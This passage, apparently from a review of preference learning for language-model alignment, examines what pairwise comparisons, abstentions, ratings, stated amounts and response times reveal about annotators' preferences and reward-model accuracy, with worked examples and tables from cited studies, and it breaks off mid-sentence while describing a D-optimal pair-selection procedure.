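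### Asking the same person twice

Two different people disagree about a pair with probability (1 − μ²)/2. If one person answers the same question twice, the answers conflict with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Stable disagreement is therefore twice the difference:

τ = 2 × (disagreement between people − disagreement within a person).

With a 70-30 split, two people disagree 42% of the time. If individuals contradict themselves 20% of the time, τ is 0.44, about half the largest value the split allows. If they contradict themselves 42% of the time, there is no stable disagreement.

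If answers split evenly, we can estimate τ with a standard error of at most 0.05 by having about 400 people answer the same question twice, provided we have plenty of single answers to estimate μ. A dataset with thousands of different prompts can't repeat every comparison this often, so in practice we would estimate an average over many similar pairs.

The formula requires a person's two answers to be independent, apart from the stable opinion behind them. Saravanan and colleagues assume this and test their methods only on synthetic data generated from their own model. With forced choices alone, the methods did about as well as guessing at identifying the right response to disagreement. Adding repeated answers separated stable disagreement from noise but not indifference from noise, and adding an abstain option did the reverse. With both, the methods reliably distinguished all three. These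 results confirm the algebra but don't show that people answer independently.

If a person remembers and repeats the earlier answer with probability r, the estimate rises from τ to

τ + r(1 − μ² − τ).

Suppose answers to a pair split evenly and all the variation is momentary noise, so the true τ is 0. If people repeat their first answer from memory 30% of the time, the estimate is 0.30, and noise is mistaken for stable preferences. Tastes that change between the two occasions bias the estimate downward.

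Someone with no preference can also mislead us by always picking the response on the left. This habit looks like a stable opinion if the layout stays the same when we repeat the comparison, but like noise if we randomise the layout each time. Varying the delay before the repeat partly checks whether people are remembering their earlier answers. If people agree with themselves much more often after a minute than after a week, the one-minute figure probably overstates stable disagreement, although some people may also have changed their minds during the week.

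### Letting people abstain

An abstain option measures α directly, as the share of people who use it. Suppose forced choices split 70-30, but when people can abstain, 55% choose the favourite, 15% choose the other item and 30% abstain. Then α is 0.30 and the average answer is still 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.4, but τ could be anything from 0 to 0.54. Repeated forced choices would determine τ but not α, so we need both kinds of question to determine all three numbers.

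Comparing the two formats also tests the assumptions. If people without a preference choose at random when forced, and everyone else answers the same way in both formats, the two should give the same μ. A clear difference would show that people without a preference lean one way when forced, or that some people with a preference abstain to save effort.

Even then, an abstention can mean several things. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes people who find a choice morally weighty but feel conflicted from those who think the stakes are too low to matter. A forced choice records both groups as decisive, and a single abstain button doesn't distinguish them, but a follow-up question could. Training methods can also use some of this information. *TODO*, for example, extends the Bradley-Terry model to include ties and uses it to train language models.

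### Choosing among three responses

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) ask when we can learn the whole distribution of tastes in a population. In their model, a response has known features, such as length, and each person's score for it is a weighted sum of these features, with weights that differ from person to person. Each person answers one question.

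Pooled pairwise comparisons can't identify how weights are distributed across people. If half the people have certain weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, the answers for every pair split evenly, whatever the weights are. More generally, two equally large groups with opposite tastes together add 50-50 answers to the pool, just as people with no preference would.

A choice among three responses breaks this symmetry. Suppose one response is long, the other two are of medium length, and all three are otherwise equal. A person who gives length the weight w chooses the long one with probability exp(w)/(exp(w) + 2).

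| Weights on length | Long response wins against one medium response | Long response wins against two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 50% | 33% |
| 2 for half, −2 for half | 50% | 43% |
| 4 for half, −4 for half | 50% | 49% |

Nearly all the people who like length choose the long response, while those who dislike it split between the other two. The long response's share therefore grows as the disagreement gets stronger.

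Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues published in 2012. It says that a single choice from three or more options per person, from an unlimited number of people, identifies the distribution of weights under three conditions:

1. The features of the responses vary freely over a range around zero.
2. People's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.
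3. Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, such as its mean and variance, to determine it.

The theorem also depends on the weighted-sum model, which links choices about different responses. Without such a link, three-way choices can fail, as the four-item example shows. The independence condition is doubtful when people write their own prompts, because people with different tastes may ask different questions.

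The paper tests the idea with simulated people who choose phrases that fit their personality. Two of the three personality types have exactly opposite weights, and each person answers once. The algorithm uses DPO, which trains on comparisons without first estimating scores, to train a separate language model for each group it finds. The table shows how often the best-matching model predicted each type's preferences.

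| Training data and method | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Groups found from pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Groups found from choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known types, with more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposed types, as the theory predicts, but the results remained far below those with known types. Part of the gain may come from the extra information each three-way choice gives about scores.

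### How many answers per person

Several answers from each person can also identify groups. EM-DPO, an algorithm by Chidambaram and colleagues, alternates between two steps. It uses each annotator's answers to calculate how likely that person is to belong to each group. Then it retrains each group's model, giving more weight to annotators who are more likely to belong to that group.

The number of answers needed to identify a person's group depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose two groups are the same size, and one chooses the longer response 90% of the time while the other chooses it 10% of the time. One answer then identifies a person's group with 90% confidence. If the figures are 60% and 40%, it takes about 37 answers on average to reach 95% confidence.

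This calculation assumes that we know how each group answers. If we have to learn that as well, two answers per person to the same question aren't enough, even for two groups. Suppose that in one population, half the people choose an item with probability 0.8 and half with 0.2. In a second population, 30% choose it with probability 0.96 and 70% with 0.30. In both populations, people choose the item half the time, and 34% choose it both times when asked twice. A third answer distinguishes them, because 24% of people in the first population choose the item exactly twice out of three times, compared with 17% in the second.

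In general, K groups require 2K − 1 independent answers per person to the same question, because there are K preference probabilities and K − 1 group sizes to learn, and each additional answer provides one new equation. Answers to different questions can replace repeated answers if the groups differ on those questions. Learning one person's weights in the feature model requires questions that vary in at least as many independent ways as there are features, and enough answers to average out the noise. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this impractical for realistic reward models, which developers train on preference data to score responses, because these models have very many features.

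Identifying the groups may also make little difference to predictions. In another of their tests, simulated people each answered 32 poll questions, following real response patterns from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Averaged over the four countries, a single model predicted 73.0% of preferences correctly, EM-DPO 73.5%, and models trained with the countries known 74.0%.

### Averaging over people who disagree

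A developer who has to offer everyone the same model might want to choose responses by their average score across people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons can't determine even the order of these averages. For example, if everyone scores A 0.2 higher than B, A wins 55% of the time under Bradley-Terry. A also wins 55% of the time if three quarters of people score A higher by 1 and one quarter score B higher by 5, but in that case B's average score is 0.5 higher than A's.

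Two answers from the same person allow a partial correction. The probability that someone chooses A twice, minus the square of A's overall preference probability, is the variance of preference probabilities between people. This is a quarter of τ. Shirali and colleagues convert it into an approximate variance of the margins and use that to adjust the fit for the curve of the logistic function. The adjustment works well in some cases and badly in others:

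| Margins in the population | True average | Estimate from pooled answers | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for half, −1 for half | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 1 for three quarters, −5 for one quarter | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

In the lower row, the correction moves the estimate further from the truth. It uses only the variance, which can't show that the minority has much stronger preferences than the majority.

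We can find the average margin exactly if someone from every group answers every question. Suppose three groups have a margin of 1 and a fourth, equally large group has a margin of −5. If we keep only the comparisons on which all four representatives agree, the log odds that they agree on A rather than B equal the sum of their margins, which is −2. Dividing by four gives the correct average of −0.5. But the representatives agree only 2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any method that trains the language model directly on such data can reach the right answer under Bradley-Terry only if it discards every disagreement.

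The researchers tried the unanimity method with three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The resulting reward model ranked 93.9% of test pairs in the same order as the true average score, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous answers. But the researchers generated new answers for each pair until all three groups agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the answers they discarded.

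We can use all the answers by fitting a separate reward model for each group and averaging the models' scores. This takes more training and storage, and we have to know which group each annotator belongs to. Strong minority preferences also take many comparisons to measure. For the group with a margin of −5, we need about 600 comparisons to estimate the margin with a standard error of 0.5.

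## What comparisons leave out about strength of preference

If someone always picks the item they prefer, their answers reveal the order of the items but not how far apart they are. Suppose one taster scores three coffees 10, 9 and 0, and another scores them 10, 1 and 0. Neither makes mistakes, so they answer every comparison identically. But the first taster would hardly mind getting the second-best coffee, while the second would mind a lot.

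Inconsistent answers can reveal strength of preference, since the Bradley-Terry model converts win rates into margins between scores. But to read a margin as a strength of preference, we have to know how strength of preference determines the probability of each answer. Suppose X beats Y 80% of the time. If an item's value is its score, X is worth 1.39 more than Y. If its value is the exponential of its score, X is worth four times as much as Y, which could mean values of 4 and 1 or 0.04 and 0.01. Both definitions of value predict the same answers to every comparison, so no amount of comparison data can decide between them.

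### Learning an order and learning a utility

In economics, an option's utility is a number that represents how much someone values it. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) study a person who chooses without errors between pairs of options from a continuous range, such as bundles of goods. After each choice, an experimenter picks a ranking of all the options that is consistent with the choices so far.

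Without further assumptions, an order estimated from pairwise comparisons can remain badly wrong however many questions the experimenter asks. Suppose the person always prefers larger numbers, and the experimenter asks about fractions between 0 and 1. After any finite number of questions, some continuous preference fits every answer but still ranks 0 above 1. Chambers and colleagues prove that the estimated orders converge to the true one if, among other conditions, the person's preference and the experimenter's estimates both rank more of every good above less.

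Utilities are harder to learn, even under these conditions. Suppose the options are sums of money x between $0 and $1, and after k answers the experimenter chooses the utility xᵏ. This utility fits all the answers because it increases with x. But as k grows, the utility of every sum below a dollar approaches zero. Chambers and colleagues prove that some sequence of fitted utilities converges to the true one, but the experimenter can't tell from the answers which sequence to choose.

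### When choice frequencies measure something else

Even when people's answers vary, the variation may have little to do with strength of preference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two corrections to a chatbot's response. One removes an obvious spelling mistake and the other dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so Bradley-Terry gives the two corrections about the same margin.

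Attention can even reverse their order. Suppose annotators choose the better response if they notice the difference and toss a coin if they don't:

| Difference between the responses | Annotators who notice it | Better response wins | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | 95% | 97.5% | 3.66 |
| Dangerous dose of a medicine | 20% | 60% | 0.41 |

The fitted margin for the spelling mistake is nine times as large. More comparisons would only make this figure more precise. Difficult comparisons have a similar effect, because they move the preference probability towards one half even when the choice matters a lot.

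Whitfill and Slocum add that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, and a single comparison can't show how often each would win. A reward model has to estimate this from comparisons of similar pairs.

### Ratings against comparisons

Cardinal feedback measures strength of preference directly by asking people for a number. If people compared two items by privately rating both and picking the higher, ratings would always be at least as informative as comparisons, since we could convert them into comparisons ourselves. Shah and colleagues tested this idea in seven tasks on Mechanical Turk. Each task had 10 to 25 items and 100 workers, who were randomly assigned to give either comparisons or ratings. The researchers then converted the ratings to comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items got the higher number.

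| Task | Errors, comparisons | Errors, converted ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising slogans | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
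| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The slogans and search results have no true answers, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. Comparisons had fewer errors than ratings in six of the seven tasks, although some of the differences are small, and they took less time in all seven. People therefore don't seem to compare two items by rating each and subtracting.

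Shah and colleagues also compared the two kinds of feedback in theory. They modeled a rating as the item's score plus normal noise, and a comparison with Thurstone's model. Apart from constant factors, the error in the estimated scores depends on the number of answers and items in the same way for both. Which kind works better therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and on the range of the scores.

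For many items of nearly equal quality, a Fisher information calculation shows that comparisons are more accurate than the same number of ratings if the standard deviation of their noise is less than about 1.13 times that of a rating. If people compared items by subtracting one private rating from another, this ratio would be 1.41, and it would take about 1,570 comparisons to match the accuracy of 1,000 ratings. Comparisons are less accurate than this calculation suggests when one item in a pair is much better than the other.

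In three of the tasks, the researchers estimated scores from the answers of five workers at a time, on a scale where the largest true score was 1. For distances, the mean squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with ratings. The corresponding errors were 0.44 and 0.51 for piano notes, and 0.36 and 0.35 for spelling. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks. For distances, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.55 with comparisons and 0.09 with ratings, even though each worker's own ratings usually put two cities in the right order. One possible reason is that a few workers gave extreme numbers, which can distort an average without changing the order of any worker's answers.

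### One strategy for many prompts

The items in each of those tasks shared a single scale. Strength of preference matters more when improving one thing makes another worse. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) studies such trade-offs in language models. In its simplified account, a model has a fixed set of strategies for answering after initial training, and later training changes only which strategy it uses for which prompts. The model can't distinguish between all prompts, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them.

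Their smallest example has three strategies and three prompts that the model can't distinguish. The table gives utilities that fit this example, with a strong version of strategy C that satisfies their conditions and a weak version for contrast.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, if strong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
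| C, if weak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With either version of C, an error-free judge ranks the strategies A, C, B on the first two prompts and B, C, A on the third. RLHF picks the strategy with the highest Borda score, which here is A. With two points for each first place and one for each second place, A has four points, C has three and B has two. A is the right choice if C is weak. If C is strong, choosing A gives up 26% of the achievable utility, because C is nearly as good as the best strategy on every prompt. No method could determine from these comparisons whether C is weak or strong.

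Comparisons would be enough if the model could recognise prompt 3, because it could then use B there and A elsewhere, for a total of 3.

Distortion, a measure from voting theory, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method achieves half the best achievable average utility. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any method that learns from error-free comparisons, there are utilities for which the distortion is at least on the order of the square root of the number of strategies. The result requires that prompts far outnumber both the model's strategies and its ways of telling prompts apart.

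A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a model has 100 strategies, and its prompts fall into ten equally large groups that it can't distinguish, each with a different favourite strategy. In one group, the favourite is worth 1 and the other strategies are worth nothing. In the other nine, every strategy is worth almost exactly 0.01, with the favourite worth very slightly more. The comparisons don't show which group has the strong preference. Choosing that group's favourite would give an average utility of 0.109, while choosing randomly among the ten favourites gives 0.019, so the ratio is about 5.7. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the ratio is about 51.

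The theorem shows that such utilities exist for every model, but not how often they occur in practice. A model that sorts its prompts well may avoid most of the trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that trade-offs occur. They tracked 100 held-out comparisons during DPO training and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, although the overall loss fell. Some of these increases could be due to overfitting.

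Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck or revise its reasoning, is a strategy like C. It makes answers longer, which is a small drawback on easy problems, but it can lead to a correct answer on a hard one. They chose two correct responses to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the response without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This shows how comparisons could discourage a useful strategy. But because both responses in every pair were correct, the test leaves out the cases where backtracking makes the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so it doesn't measure how large the loss would be.

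### Trade-offs between people

Zhao and colleagues' theorem holds even if all the comparisons come from one person. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study conflicts between people who value the same responses differently. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model, in which the margin is β times the difference in utility. The largest possible margin is therefore β. If β is large, people's answers nearly always follow their preferences.

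When each person answers one question, strong preferences can disappear from the pooled data. Suppose β is 5, and 9.2% of people give option A a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The remaining 90.8% give A a utility of 0 and every other option 0.04. A wins 99.3% of its comparisons with the first group and 45.0% with the rest, which averages to 50% over everyone. The other options also tie with each other, so every comparison is evenly split, although A's average utility is 0.092 and that of the other options is 0.036. If there are many options, a method can do hardly better than guess which one is A from these data.

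Gölz and colleagues use populations like this to prove that, when there are many options and each person gives one answer, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a model towards the von Neumann winner, achieves this bound. If RLHF puts no limit on how far training can move the model, its distortion is provably at most the square of this number.

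| Largest margin β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the starting one. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while the bound for NLHF stays the same. RLHF fits a single set of scores, which can be inaccurate for pairs that judges rarely compared, and keeping the model close to the starting one can force it to choose between those responses.

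These are worst cases, and the loss can be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from real ratings of four coffees. NLHF's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. Their method, which can give different groups different responses, reduced it to 1.08. They also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite that the model is allowed to give them.

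### Why the results are compatible

Shah and colleagues find that comparisons can recover scores about as well as ratings can, while the distortion results show that comparisons can miss much of the achievable utility. The difference lies in what each analysis assumes about the answers:

| Answers | What unlimited data reveal | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, from one shared set of scores, with a known noise curve | All the margins | None |
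| Error-free, on many prompts | The order on each prompt | Grows at least as the square root of the number of strategies |
| Noisy, one per person, with different tastes | The average preference probability for each pair | At least about β/2 when β is large |

Gölz and colleagues point out that if a single person gave many noisy answers to each comparison, those answers would reveal all of that person's margins and remove the loss. Pooling single answers from different people gives only the average of their preference probabilities. Because the logistic curve flattens at large margins, a very strong preference raises this average by less than in proportion to its strength. The curve is nearly straight when all margins are small, which is why the unavoidable loss is only about 8% when β is 1.

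We may therefore learn less about strength of preference when answers are more reliable. As β grows, people make fewer mistakes, and their choices approach error-free answers, which show only the order of their preferences.

Zhao and colleagues accept that noise can reveal margins in principle, but they doubt that it tracks strength consistently in practice or that we would know the right curve. They also consider treating an item's utility as its Bradley-Terry strength. Multiplying every utility on a prompt by 100 then doesn't change any of the probabilities, so we can't tell from the answers which prompts matter most. In this case, the lower bound on distortion grows in proportion to the number of strategies, even with noisy answers.

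### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum reach a similar impossibility result with a shorter proof. They consider two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers would give the same comparisons but want different models, so any method that learns only from error-free comparisons must fail one of them.

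To measure importance directly, the researchers asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another. The annotators gave more than 25,000 answers about conversations from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. They reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing a response. The researchers then modified DPO to fit the difference between the two responses' implied scores to the stated amount.

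In one test, annotators compared two simulated models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. The modified method favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods gave different results in 48 cases, and the modified one matched the annotators' preference in 92% of them. In a larger simulation, where a reward model supplied exact margins, the modified method's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's. Human answers are much noisier than these margins, so the gain from real data could be smaller.

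The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the annotators' actual answers:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with annotators' choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
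| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts does better on important differences and worse on style, which fits their argument. But the gaps between the two models are mostly small, Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them, and both models agree with the annotators only slightly more often than chance.

A common objection to cardinal feedback is that people use numbers differently. Money gives everyone the same unit, but a richer annotator may name larger amounts for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. This corrects for wealth, but it also removes any real difference in how much annotators care overall, which we would need to know to settle a conflict between them. The annotators also didn't have to pay the amounts they named.

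In a graded comparison, annotators say whether a response is slightly or much better. This is easier than answering a question about money, but the grades have no fixed size. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection to rating scales, on which a 5 is not worth five times as much as a 1. We don't know how many slight improvements would make up for one large loss. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better, which works if success is roughly all or nothing. They also cite a voting method that keeps distortion below a constant by adding a few numerical ratings to the comparisons. The number of ratings needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

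### Response times

Since people tend to take longer over near-ties, response times may also reveal strength without an extra question. The standard explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. The larger the margin, the faster the evidence builds up. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a version that reduces to Bradley-Terry if we ignore the times. With the threshold held fixed, it gives the following averages:

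| Margin | Probability of choosing the better item | Average time, relative to an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.33 |

Choices alone barely distinguish a margin of 4 from a margin of 6, but the average response time is almost a third shorter at 6. Response times are therefore most useful when the margin is large and choices provide little information about its size. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, give an estimator whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n answers under this model. They add that even experiments not designed to study response times have time stamps from which the times can be recovered.

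How well response times measure strength of preference depends on the model that links the two. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) assumes that response time depends on how easily a person can tell two options apart, which is different from how much the choice matters. An annotator can spot a spelling mistake at once but may need several minutes to find a wrong dose, so response times, like choice frequencies, could make the spelling mistake look more important. Long responses also take longer to read, and some people read faster than others. We would have to correct for both before treating a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference.

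## Which comparisons help train a reward model

The items discussed so far have mostly been few enough for judges to compare many times. A reward model has to score a language model's responses to prompts, and the number of possible responses is practically unlimited. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons can contain 20,000 different responses, each compared only once. Its comparison graph then consists of 10,000 separate edges. If every response had its own unrelated score, comparing one pair would provide no information about any other pair.

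A reward model computes scores from features that many responses share, so a comparison between two responses can also affect the scores of others. If annotators often prefer answers that cite sources, the model learns to score such answers higher, including new ones. How much a comparison helps therefore depends on which features differ between the two responses and whether other comparisons already cover those differences.

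### The information in feature differences

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of d features. In a language model, the features are usually the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. If w is the list of weights and z is the list of differences between two responses' features, the margin is wᵀz.

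Anything the two responses have in common cancels out of z. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward doesn't change any preference probability. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore can't determine how high the scores for one prompt should be relative to those for another.

Zhu and colleagues summarise a dataset of n comparisons by the matrix

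V = (1/n) Σ z zᵀ,

where the sum runs over the comparisons. If each item has a feature of its own, which is 1 for that item and 0 for the rest, V is the Laplacian of the comparison graph. They prove that, if the features and weights are bounded, the maximum likelihood weights ŵ satisfy

(ŵ − w)ᵀ V (ŵ − w) ≤ constant × (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here γ is the value of p(1 − p) at a large margin, so the bound contains the exponential factor caused by saturation.

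We can bound the squared error in the weights themselves by dividing the right-hand side by the smallest eigenvalue of V. This eigenvalue measures how much the compared responses differ along the combination of features that the data cover worst. If it is zero, we can change the weights in some direction without changing the probability of any answer in the dataset.

The matrix V ignores how predictable the answers are. Weighting each comparison by p(1 − p) gives the Fisher information matrix,

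I = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ.

Suppose responses have two features, length and accuracy, and the responses in each pair differ by one unit in both. The table shows what we can learn from 1,000 comparisons when all the margins are small. Its last two columns give the standard error of the margin for two kinds of new pair.

| Pairs in which the longer response is also more accurate | Smallest eigenvalue of V | Long and accurate against short and inaccurate | Long and inaccurate against short and accurate |
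|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.063 | No estimate possible |
| 950 | 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

In the first row, a reward model that scores responses only by length fits the data as well as one that scores them only by accuracy. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, but 50 pairs in which the shorter response is more accurate begin to distinguish them.

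Annotators sometimes rank several responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. The developers of OpenAI's InstructGPT split each ranking into all its pairs and treated these as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that this still leads to the right weights, but that using the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient with large samples. Because the pairs from one ranking are not independent, a ranking of four equally good responses contains six pairs but only as much information as about 3.8 separate comparisons under the Plackett-Luce model.

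### Margin and connectivity

A reward model can have inaccurate weights and still order most responses correctly. Pukdee and colleagues bound its accuracy, which they define as the share of test pairs that it puts in the true order. They start from the fact that an estimated margin has the right sign if its error is smaller than the true margin. For any threshold k, the model can therefore misorder a pair only if the true margin is below k or the error is above k. The share of pairs with an error above k is at most the mean squared error divided by k². This gives

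accuracy ≥ P(|true margin| ≥ k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity),

where D is a constant. The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks with the number of comparisons. The bound holds for every k, so we can use whichever value gives the highest guarantee.

Connectivity here extends the earlier measure for graphs to any class of reward models. It is the lowest value of a ratio calculated for any two candidate reward models. The numerator is the average squared difference between their margins on the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance, across test responses to the same prompt, of the difference between their scores. Connectivity is low if two candidates nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree about the test responses, like the models that reward only length or only accuracy. For linear reward models, it is the smallest eigenvalue of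 a covariance matrix of features.

Suppose the true margins of the test pairs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the estimated margins have a mean squared error of 0.04. The bound then guarantees an accuracy of 59%. Doubling the connectivity halves the bound on the squared error, which raises the guaranteed accuracy to 68%. Doubling every true margin instead, without changing the errors, raises it to 74%. If the errors were normally distributed, the actual accuracy would be about 96% even without either change, so the bound is more useful for identifying what improves accuracy than for predicting how accurate a model will be.

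### Tests with easy and hard negatives

Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors in the same simulated setting as their experiment with cycles, with 16 responses to each of 16 prompts. To test the effect of margins, they spaced the scores for each prompt evenly while keeping their order. This increased the smallest margins and improved accuracy, most of all on the pairs whose original margins were smallest. The improvement shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

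They then varied the losing responses, or negatives, by drawing each with probability proportional to exp(α × score), for values of α from −16 to 16. Very low values select bad responses (easy negatives), and very high values select good ones (hard negatives). Both extremes gave low connectivity and poor accuracy. Moderate values gave higher connectivity, which usually came with higher accuracy.

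These results show the effect of drawing both responses from the same end of the score range, not the effect of choosing clear or close pairs. To keep the true scores the same, the researchers had to draw the winners with probability proportional to exp((α + 1) × score). At α = 16, a response with a score of 0.9 is about 600 times as likely to be the loser as one with a score of 0.5, and about 900 times as likely to be the winner. Both responses therefore usually come from the top of the range, and at α = −16 both usually come from the bottom. Connectivity falls in either case because most of the 16 responses rarely appear.

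In a third test, the researchers chose the distribution of losers to maximise connectivity. This improved accuracy when the margins were large but not when they were very small, because then even a well-connected dataset left errors larger than the margins.

### Four preference datasets

The same paper includes a test on real data. For each of four public datasets, Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear reward model on 10,000 comparisons, using features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights they kept fixed. They tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback pairs and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

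| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have large margins but low connectivity to the test pairs. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the two datasets' emphasis on safety, whereas UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP has the highest connectivity but the smallest margins, and UltraFeedback is fairly high on both.

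The bound contains connectivity multiplied by a squared margin. Computing this product from the two columns gives similar values for SHP (1,180) and UltraFeedback (1,140), and much lower values for HH-RLHF (380) and PKU-SafeRLHF (90). The product separates the two better datasets from the two worse ones but doesn't explain the order within either pair. PKU-SafeRLHF's small lead over HH-RLHF could be chance, but UltraFeedback's lead of almost four points over SHP is too large to be chance.

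UltraFeedback also had an advantage because its training and test pairs came from the same source. The datasets differ in many other ways, such as who or what labelled them, and four datasets are too few to separate the effects of these differences. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, produced the test labels, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

The margins are also hard to interpret because they come from the trained reward models. Under Bradley-Terry, a margin of 10 means the better response wins 99.995% of the time, which is far more consistent than annotators usually are. Such margins may partly reflect overfitting. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure or increase the true margins in practice, since nobody knows the true scores.

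### Choosing pairs by Fisher information

If responses cost little to generate, a developer can produce many candidate pairs and pay annotators to label only the most useful ones. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) selects these pairs using the Fisher information matrix. Each pair contributes p(1 − p)zzᵀ to this matrix, where p is the predicted probability that the first response is preferred and z is the difference between the two responses' features. A pair is therefore more informative when the features differ more and the outcome is harder to predict. These aims often conflict, because responses with very different features also tend to differ in quality, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

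The conflict is simplest with a single feature whose weight is 1. The margin then equals the feature difference z, and the comparison's information about the weight is z²p(1 − p).

| Feature difference | Preference probability | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.089 |

The most informative pair is one that the better response wins about 92% of the time. A near-tie is best for measuring the margin between two fixed items, but here it reveals almost nothing because the two responses are almost the same. With several features, closely matched responses can still be very different, for example if one is more accurate and the other is clearer. Comparing them reveals a lot about how annotators weigh accuracy against clarity.

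Shen and colleagues use D-optimal design. The determinant it maximises is the product of the information matrix's eigenvalues, so a batch of pairs that neglects any combination of features gets a low value. Their procedure repeats these steps:

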